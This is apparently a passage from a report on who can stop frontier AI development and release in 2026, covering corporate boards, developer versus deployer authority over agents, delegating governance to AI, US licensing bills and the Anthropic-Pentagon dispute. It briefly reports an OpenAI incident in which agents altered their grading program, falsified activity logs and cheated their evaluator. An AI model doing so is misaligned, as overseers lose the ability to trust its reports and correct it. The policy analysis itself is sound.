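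OpenAI also provides the best-known case of formal authority failing. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had every right to do. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. The staff won because they could leave and the company was worth little without them, not because they knew more than the board. Real authority can therefore come from being hard to replace as well as from having information.

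Google DeepMind is part of Google and has no trust or foundation above it. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, plans for handling dangerous capabilities go to internal councils for approval. Google's management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet, sit above those councils. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

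Each company therefore has someone who can say no, but that person is an insider or sits on a body closely tied to it. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, as far as they could see, no laboratory had described who outside the company could stop anything.

### Why a company may not use its power to stop

Even a person with a clear right to stop may not use it while rivals carry on. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He argued that AI had begun to help build its successors faster, and that a more capable version of the OpenAI swarm could do catastrophic damage. Days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned, accusing the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow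 AI Development*). According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but thought the details still needed work.

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others." Elsewhere they summarise these leaders as saying that none of them can slow down alone, which is too strong if taken literally, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training that summer. Amodei's plan also separates what a company can do alone from what requires others. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with staff-like access, without waiting for anyone. Common limits on speed would need the rest of the industry and some government help, because some forms of coordination are legally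 difficult. A third step would need agreement with authoritarian governments.

A simple game shows why a pause is hard to start. The numbers below are invented. They give the value of each outcome to one company, and its rival is in the same position.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 2 |

The company does better by continuing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival continues. Both therefore continue and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they could get by pausing together. A promise to pause doesn't help unless there is a penalty for breaking the promise, because each would otherwise gain by breaking it.

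If racing ahead alone were instead so dangerous that it was worth only 2.5, even to the winner, each company would do better to pause as long as its rival paused too. Each would then need only proof that the other had stopped. Embedded evaluators could supply this proof, and Amodei presents them as the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. They would not be enough in the original game. Which game applies depends largely on how dangerous the companies' leaders believe the next models to be, and the leaders may disagree.

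Several sources document the commercial pressure on AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down unilaterally. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. By his reading of the share filing, Anthropic will host evaluators but will not otherwise limit its pace unilaterally, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The Times of Israel reports that the US president responded to the call for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins".

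Some people inside the companies disagree with this gloomy logic. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. In November, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to announce first voluntary steps towards a proposed law that would include speed limits on self-improvement. He also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. By the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, this promise is not yet a checkable answer, because it sets no numerical trigger for stopping and leaves the judgement to the company.

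Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but asks why the industry should police itself, especially when led by a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The criticism is somewhat unfair to Amodei, who wants governments to make the evaluators compulsory, but it does apply to the period before such a law exists, when the companies alone decide how fast to go.

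The game also applies only to a pause meant to slow the whole field, where one company's restraint achieves little unless others follow. But when a company finds a serious fault in its own model, stopping protects its customers and spares it lawsuits. Competition from rivals is then a much weaker excuse for continuing.

### Developer or deployer

Once a model is released, a different dispute arises over who has the final say on each action it takes. Companies now let agents send files, change software and grant access to accounts. Wang compares giving the developer of the most capable models a privileged position with leaving final authority to the deployer.

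The case for giving developers decision authority is that they run the training and the tests, so they see dangerous capabilities first, sometimes before any customer could. Because some mistakes are irreversible, the argument goes, the power to prevent them should be as close as possible to where the danger first appears. Wang cites Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* as an example. By Wang's account, Amodei wants frontier models tested and audited, and unsafe releases blocked or reversed.

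The argument for letting the deployer decide is that it knows the context of each action. A developer sees only a command to send a file, while the deployer knows whether the recipient is an approved law firm or a stranger, whether the contract allows the transfer and who must approve it. The deployer will also have to answer to the regulator or the customer afterwards. Wang scores both positions on six criteria.

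| Criterion | What it asks | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Does the decider bear the results? | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Context sensitivity | Can it tell apart actions that look alike but differ locally? | Moderate | Strong |
| Runtime portability | Does the arrangement survive a change of software or supplier? | Weak | Strong |
| Evidentiary closure | Does it leave a record that a later reviewer can use? | Moderate | Strong |
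| Frontier-risk visibility | Can it spot dangerous capabilities early? | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | Does it avoid giving a few companies still more power? | Weak | Strong |

The deployer wins on five of the six criteria, but Wang chose them and has a stake in the result. He designed Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, a system that attaches a certificate to each action an agent takes, and he acknowledges that this may bias the paper. His system offers portable records, so a sceptic might exclude runtime portability and evidentiary closure, though the deployer would still lead by three to one. Counting criteria is a poor method anyway, because a developer's early view of a model that could help someone start an epidemic might outweigh everything else in the table.

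Wang concludes that developers should decide whether to release a capability, scale it up or connect it to dangerous tools, and that deployers should decide whether a particular action goes ahead. If an action raises both kinds of risk, developers and deployers should both have a say. He accepts that customers vary in competence and cannot see a model's hidden faults, so he wants developers to set minimum safeguards and disclose more. A firm that runs everything on one supplier's system, for low-risk internal tasks, might need only the supplier's controls.

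The two camps disagree less than Wang's framing suggests. A scheme for blocking unsafe releases gives someone power over developers, but it does not require developers to approve a bank's payments. The real conflict comes from the developer's practical power over its customers, because the developer can change how a model behaves, make it refuse certain tasks or cut off access.

Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. He wants to give such people more authority. The same finding could also support legislation that makes developers answer for more of what their models do.

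### An agent about to change a prescription

Wang's worked examples come from ordinary business, so a hospital is a useful test. Suppose an agent monitors test results and can change prescriptions. At 3 a.m., a blood test suggests that a patient's kidneys are failing, and the agent is about to halve the dose of an antibiotic that the kidneys clear.

The night doctor knows that the patient began dialysis that evening and that a specialist set the dose to account for it, neither of which the developer can know. Wang's argument works well for this decision, and final authority belongs with the hospital and the prescriber it has put in charge.

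His premise about consequences fits less well, because the hospital may face a lawsuit but the patient may lose a kidney or die. If bearing the worst consequences conferred final authority, the patient would have it, but patients normally have only the right to refuse treatment. The hospital's knowledge of the case and its professional duty to the patient better support its claim.

If the developer's engineers discover that the latest version of the agent misreads units in long medical records, they should be able to disable its prescribing function everywhere at once, without asking each hospital. Under dual control, either the hospital or the developer can refuse to let the agent act, but any other change needs both to agree. Refusal can also do harm. If only the agent was monitoring patients for kidney failure, switching it off ends that monitoring, so the hospital and developer need to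 agree beforehand who takes over and how quickly.

A hospital doctor can also have formal authority over an agent's decisions but little real control. If she has to approve 200 changes in an eight-hour shift, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, even with no other work. If she can check only one in ten properly, the agent has real authority over most of the rest. The hospital could let routine changes through automatically and send her only the risky ones. She would then formally approve fewer changes but have more real authority.

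Somebody also has to own the agent. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which each agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs and an expiry date. Without such an entry, a hospital's agent may keep adjusting doses under instructions from a doctor who left a year ago.

### Leaving governance decisions to AI

The prescription agent makes decisions about patients, but an AI system could also make decisions about AI, such as which models need closer testing. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in administrative law, the rules that American legislatures and courts use to control expert agencies. Delegating to an agency poses a similar problem, since the agency usually knows more about its field than the legislature that created it and may drift from its purpose.

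He draws five lessons. Lawmakers can balance an agency's competence against the risk of drift, because they have done so for decades. They should delegate for limited purposes and keep some matters for themselves. Procedure can partly make up for a lack of understanding. Public participation improves decisions and makes them more legitimate. Relying on someone else's expertise is often sensible.

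Applied to AI, the lessons become conditions:

- People give the system a defined task and a guiding principle, much as Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle".
- People keep the gravest choices, or at least direct them closely. Caputo suggests critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI as candidates.
- The system follows a fixed procedure and gives its true reasons, as American courts require of agencies, which may not invent a justification afterwards.
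- Members of the public can comment, and the system has to respond to what they say.

Caputo applies this to three cases. In the first, an AI system might propose the threshold at which a company must run a full risk evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. In the second, an AI system might allocate a company's red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, and a human would have to approve large shifts. The third concerns systems that already decide how much computing power each user gets. Caputo thinks people may one day need procedural rights against such systems, like those welfare recipients have.

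The demand for true reasons is the most important and the hardest to meet. A judge can read an agency's file and question its officials to check its reasons. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, agents in the OpenAI incident altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. Caputo hopes that researchers will learn to read a model's internal workings and written reasoning well enough to give a better guarantee of true reasons than human agencies can. They may succeed, but until they do, a model's explanation is weaker evidence than an official's sworn testimony.

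The analogy is strained in other ways. Officials fear dismissal and disgrace, but it is unclear what an AI system has to lose. Courts often take months to review one agency rule, and a model could make thousands of allocation decisions in that time. An AI system that sets the testing rules for its own successor, or for a rival's model, may also have a conflict of interest that reassignment cannot remove. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law often fits AI badly.

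An official who cannot judge a threshold proposed by a model will usually approve it. The official then has formal authority over the number, but the model has real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense. Approval means more if the official has a second team that can work out the threshold independently, at least for a sample of cases.

The same spare capacity matters for taking back a delegated decision. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old rule that judges must defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Courts could take that task back because judges still knew how to interpret statutes. A company that lets a model set its risk thresholds and dismisses its analysts would keep the right to overrule the model, but might have nobody left who could tell when to do so.

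## Government power to block a model's release

The state is the most obvious outsider that could stop a company from releasing a model. In June 2026 the US government restricted who could use two new frontier models, although Congress had never passed a law for that purpose. By December members of Congress were promoting several rival bills to create such a power.

### Notification, testing, halting and licensing

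People who want government control over releases may mean any of four powers. A power to be notified requires a company to tell officials certain things, such as that it has begun a very large training run. A power to test lets officials, or outsiders they accept, examine the model. Testing can have a modest purpose. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would create a federal testing programme to collect data on which Congress can base later oversight.

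A power to halt lets officials order a company to stop. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. A licensing power requires a company to get approval before it acts, and can apply to development as well as release. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Ban Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support, would in effect require a permit to work on "advanced" AI at all, and that the worst offenders would face 20 years in prison. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would define "advanced" and could keep changing the definition.

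| Power | What the company must do | If officials are still undecided on release day |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Report to the government | The model goes out |
| Testing | Open the model to examination | The model goes out, unless the law makes it wait for the test |
| Halt | Stop when ordered | The model goes out |
| Licensing | Wait for approval | The model stays in |

The power to test a model and the power to halt it depend on each other. A department that can halt a model but has no right to test it will usually learn of the danger from the company, a journalist or a victim. CAISI has had the opposite problem, since it could test models but not halt them.

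### Review before release in 2026

CAISI's voluntary tests began with OpenAI and Anthropic. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that many other leading labs later offered their models too. The White House wanted little more than voluntary testing until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks.

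On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its first section presents the refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation as an achievement. Part of the order aims to protect federal computer systems from AI-enabled attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Section 3, which covers model releases, directs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The agencies must then design a framework through which a developer may ask whether its unreleased model qualifies for review.

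The order describes this framework as voluntary, but within two weeks the government had barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model was already on the market when the government imposed what the Brennan Center (2026) calls a "chaotic federal ban". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that Amazon apparently prompted the ban by reporting a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Officials relied on export control law, without a formal test or an agreed danger threshold.

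Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. On the same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

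In early August the administration reportedly completed the promised framework and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The Center is progressive, but a right-leaning think tank reached the same diagnosis, which makes it harder to dismiss as partisan. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Without seeing the rules, developers outside the arrangement cannot prepare for the test, and voters cannot judge whether officials applied the rules fairly.

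The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force. The president signed another executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that he announced the force on 4 October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, and that he was likely to make Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, his "AI czar". The White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period ending in mid-February 2027. Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the task force first commissioned a study from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them.

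By early December the force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A study and an auditing deadline don't give the force the power to block a release, but it may still matter a great deal because it speaks for a president who has already shown he can get releases restricted.

### What an executive order can require

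The president can use an executive order to tell CAISI what to test, agencies which models to buy, and officials how to use powers Congress has already given them, but cannot use one to create a new duty for a private company.

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. Justice Robert Jackson added an opinion that lawyers now cite more than the main one. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's permission and weakest when he acts against its wishes.

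Just Security, a legal affairs site, applies the same reasoning to Executive Order 14409. The order invokes no statute that would support compulsory approval, so courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose it. The government would need an existing law that authorizes compulsory approval, or a new one.

One candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president give defence orders priority, allocate scarce materials and services, and collect information from industry. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act therefore has some history as a basis for notification, but it is a poor fit for blocking a release because Congress wrote it mainly to get companies to supply things. The government might try to stretch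 the allocation power to divert a developer's computing capacity, but that would be a strange way to keep a finished model off the market.

The government used export controls against Fable. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The theory is that giving a foreign user access to a model is an export because the model might reveal controlled technology in its answers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this theory is strained. The answers do not exist until somebody asks for them, and the Commerce Department bureau that runs the rules has said that potential access is not a release.

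The department could instead put models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule that was to add model weights to that list. The essay also considers sanctions law. The main sanctions statute exempts informational materials, though, and a chatbot's answers may well count as such.

Even if the legal argument for using export controls is sound, they cover only exports and foreigners, and give the government no direct power over an American using the model at home. This limit may matter little in practice, because a company that cannot check its users' nationality may have to switch the model off for everyone. The Foundation for American Innovation describes the government as having revoked public access to Fable altogether. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency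 in court, so the government takes less risk by relying on a weak legal theory.

Just Security's account of the law is compatible with the think tanks' account of the practice, because a court can reject an unlawful demand only if somebody sues. A frontier developer has reasons not to sue, since the government buys its products, controls its exports and can investigate it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the administration has real authority over releases (effective control) without formal authority (the legal right to decide). In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had formal authority over the company but lacked real authority. The arrangement between the administration and developers suits both sides while they get along, but it gives the least protection to a company that has fallen out with the White House.

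### Five proposals

Three of the proposals have the same basic structure, according to Hashim and colleagues. They include a Senate draft from September and a draft that Anthropic wrote. Each of the three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would displace stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides | What has to be shown |
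|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | To block: an unacceptable danger, judged with government-set standards. For an emergency order: a "serious and immediate danger" |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce regulator | The developer must obtain approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce regulator | That the model is dangerous, with no binding federal standards to judge it by |
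| Senate draft | Still in dispute | The government, to an extent still under negotiation | That the model is unsafe |
| Anthropic draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the developer may pay | A court, at the government's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the first three with sponsors from both parties (Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy). Their November outline proposes civil penalties, targeted emergency powers and due process for companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The later discussion draft requires testing before a company uses a model internally or sells it. It also lets CAISI limit how fast a developer's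 models may improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues read these clauses as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. In September he had praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill is the only one of the five that makes approval a general condition of release. Hashim and colleagues say that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which makes it a smaller change than it sounds. In practice, though, companies would have a statute to hold officials to.

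The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page House draft, the Great American AI Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft appeared. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

The bill relies on private verifiers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that the original draft already defined "independent verification organization" and "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that no legislature can write perfect rules for a technology that changes this fast. He prefers a competitive market of verifiers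 who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But developers may prefer a lenient verifier, and without binding federal standards it is harder to show that a verifier was too lenient. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other groups in urging senators to let the government set mandatory standards, because companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules".

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating the Senate draft, which would create a duty of care requiring companies to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on the talks before the senators had published any text. The main dispute was over who would run the tests,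 and Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, later set out six principles of her own (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill in October. Under the draft, an evaluator who finds an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The 72 hours do not start while the evaluator is still unsure. The government would then have to show the danger to a court before it could block the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic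 Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. No statute written for that purpose exists today, but Justice Jackson's opinion suggests how adding one could have this effect. If Congress specified when the government may block a model, a president who used export controls to block one in other circumstances would be acting against Congress's wishes. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a limit. It had also just lost a product to an improvised legal theory, so its wish for a judge's involvement is understandable.

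How a dispute reaches court may matter as much as the standard of proof. The Senate draft requires the company to sue, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to. The SAFE sponsors' promise of due process could cover either. If MONITOR or FRONTIER became law with no special rule on appeals, the Administrative Procedure Act would normally let the company sue. The judge would mostly consider whether officials had acted reasonably on the evidence in their file, rather than decide afresh whether the model was dangerous, so a regulator could often win while still uncertain about the model.

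None of these proposals is law, and any bill that Congress has not passed when its present term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately after enactment, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. Even if Congress passed the bill early in 2027, those measures would not apply until the second half of 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

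### The case for licensing

The argument for requiring approval assumes that a new model could cause a catastrophe soon after release. ARI's letter cites the summer's incidents as proof that the most advanced systems carry such risks. The incidents do show that models can break into real systems, but a licence that applied only to releases would not have covered OpenAI's internal evaluation. Anyone persuaded by this evidence should want a rule that also covers internal use, as SAFE does, or training, as the Ban Superintelligence Act does.

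The second premise is that stopping a model after release would be too late. This holds for published weights but is less convincing for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off within hours of an order. An attacker may need only those hours, or may finish before anyone notices. Still, the difference supports a stricter rule for publishing weights than for opening a hosted service to customers.

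The next premise is that developers, left to themselves, will sometimes release dangerous models. A company collects most of the revenue from an early release but bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe, and its rivals are not waiting. Developers also worry about their reputations and lawsuits, and they sometimes hold models back. But the premise can be true even if their motives are good, because a company that is unsure whether a model is dangerous will sometimes decide in its own favour.

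I think the argument's weakest premise is the last one, that a regulator would catch enough of these mistakes to justify its own.

Tests can miss dangers. In the OpenAI incident, the agents cheated their evaluator and tried to hide it. Testing is also limited by staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a gate before release "binds in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". It adds that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch.

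Drug regulation offers some evidence on both kinds of mistake, allowing a harmful product and blocking a useful one. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, was assigned a company's application to sell thalidomide. Applications then took effect automatically after a fixed period unless the agency acted. Kelsey could not prove that the drug was harmful, so she kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the period. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress tightened the rules in 1962, and the economist Sam Peltzman later estimated that the new rules had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, but others would presumably have helped patients.

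Regulators also tend to err toward delay, because the public will blame an official who approves a disaster, while few people will ever hear of one who delayed a useful model by six months. Stratfor warns that restrictions on releases threaten to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. A deadline for each decision would reduce the harm from delay, but it would also bring back Kelsey's problem, because somebody has to choose what happens if the deadline passes and the evidence is still unclear.

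Licensing may favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers. OpenAI itself once advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which lends the concern some support. It is fairly weak for now, because the Senate draft would cover only the most capable models, and Reuters named just Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them, so no small firm would need a licence. The concern would grow if the threshold stayed fixed while computing got cheaper and newcomers crossed it. Having so few licence holders is also a danger in itself, because the regulator would depend on them for its information and often for its staff.

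A licensing requirement also faces a constitutional objection, because American courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before speaking. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code can be protected speech, but courts have not settled whether model weights, which are billions of numbers that no human reads, can be protected too. The government would argue that it was regulating what the model can do, not what anyone says with it, and courts usually apply a more lenient test to such laws. If courts rejected that argument, a licensing requirement might still survive with stronger procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof there.

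The James Madison Institute objects to the power itself. It predicts that a regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power" for whichever administration inherits it. The Fable ban makes this warning more credible, since Transformer could not tell whether officials had acted out of concern for safety or to crush a company they disliked. The institute favours a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, in which companies would share models with CAISI a few weeks before release. This would need no new law, but a company could still release its model regardless of what CAISI found.

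Supporters of licensing can reply that the government can already block a model's release. Officials restricted two models in one month under secret or improvised criteria, and a statute could make them publish their criteria, give reasons and defend them in court. This is a good argument for having a statute, but a weaker one for any particular statute, because a law that lets a cabinet secretary redefine "advanced" AI at will would leave much of the arbitrary power in place.

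### A release due in a week

Suppose a company plans to release a model next Monday, and a government test has just flagged the model as possibly able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Suppose also (the figures are invented) that 20 of every 1,000 models at this level have this ability, and that the test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe |
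|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 16 | 98 |
| Cleared by the test | 4 | 882 |

Only 16 of the 114 flagged models are dangerous, so there is about a 14% chance that this one is. A second test would take three weeks.

Under a licensing rule, the flagged model would not be released on Monday. Suppose the regulator approves a model only if the probability that it is dangerous is below 1%. A model that passes its first test qualifies, at about 0.5%. The flagged model does not, and if the second test's errors are independent of the first's, a clean second result would lower the probability only to about 3.5%. The company would need a clean third test to get below 1%, and by then it would have waited six weeks. About six safe models would initially be delayed for every dangerous one.

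Under a rule that makes the state prove danger in court, the government has a week to persuade a judge. In an ordinary civil case, it would have to show that its claim is more likely true than not. To get a temporary order, it would normally have to show that it was likely to win the case. A 14% probability falls well short of both standards, so the model is released on Monday. If a second test three weeks later also flags the model, the probability rises to about 57%, which is enough for a civil case, but by then anyone may have downloaded the weights.

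The government's power to block a release depends heavily on what it has to prove. Anthropic's draft refers to a foreseeable, imminent risk, and a government lawyer could argue that a 14% chance of mass death already qualifies. The company's lawyer would answer that "imminent" means the harm must be both likely and close in time. If Congress leaves the phrase undefined, a judge will have to choose between these readings in a few days, probably with secret evidence.

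Neither rule weighs the cost of waiting against the harm it would prevent. Suppose a three-week delay costs the company and its customers $200 million, and releasing a dangerous model causes $10 billion of harm. If the model has a 14% chance of being dangerous, the expected harm is $1.4 billion. The second test would catch 80% of that, so waiting would prevent about $1.1 billion of expected harm at a cost of $200 million. On these figures, waiting is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 2.5%. If the harm were only $1 billion, the threshold would be 25%, and the flagged model should be released on time. Requiring proof on the balance of probabilities is therefore far too strict for catastrophes but reasonable for many smaller harms.

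The burden of proof also changes how a company behaves before the test. A company that needs a licence loses money every week that officials remain unsure, so it has a reason to give them data and help them finish. It also has a reason to train the model to pass the test. A company that can release a model unless the state proves it is dangerous benefits when officials know less, so it will tend to share only what the law requires.

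A regulator that carries the burden of proof can lose even when few people doubt the danger, as happened with asbestos in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, but in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of it, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail.

Merger law offers a compromise. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but to block the deal they generally have to go to court and prove their case. A similar rule for AI would delay the flagged model's release for a month, long enough for the second test, after which the government would have to prove its case or allow the release. This would suit a regulator with enough staff to run the test in three weeks, but a regulator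 without them would be no more certain after a month and the model would still be released.

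## Governments as customers: who sets the limits on use

A government that wants to keep a model away from the public may also want to use it. As a deployer, it can accept the developer's terms, try to change them, or buy elsewhere, like any other customer. Those terms usually include a usage policy, a list of things the customer agrees not to do with the model. When the customer is an army, a private company can use that list to limit how a state fights and spies. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, went to court after a dispute over two such limits.

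### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, letting a system choose and attack people without anyone approving each attack).

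In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. He also argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

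Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February. He called the concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department, and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

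Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. The company estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

The department's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. Michael cited the refusal, the company's hostile statements in the press, and its ability to change the model. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. The day after Hegseth signed the designation,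 Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of sabotage.

### Two designations and two rulings

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the department exclude a supplier whose products might expose its systems to interference. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes at once. Challenges to designations under the newer statute go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

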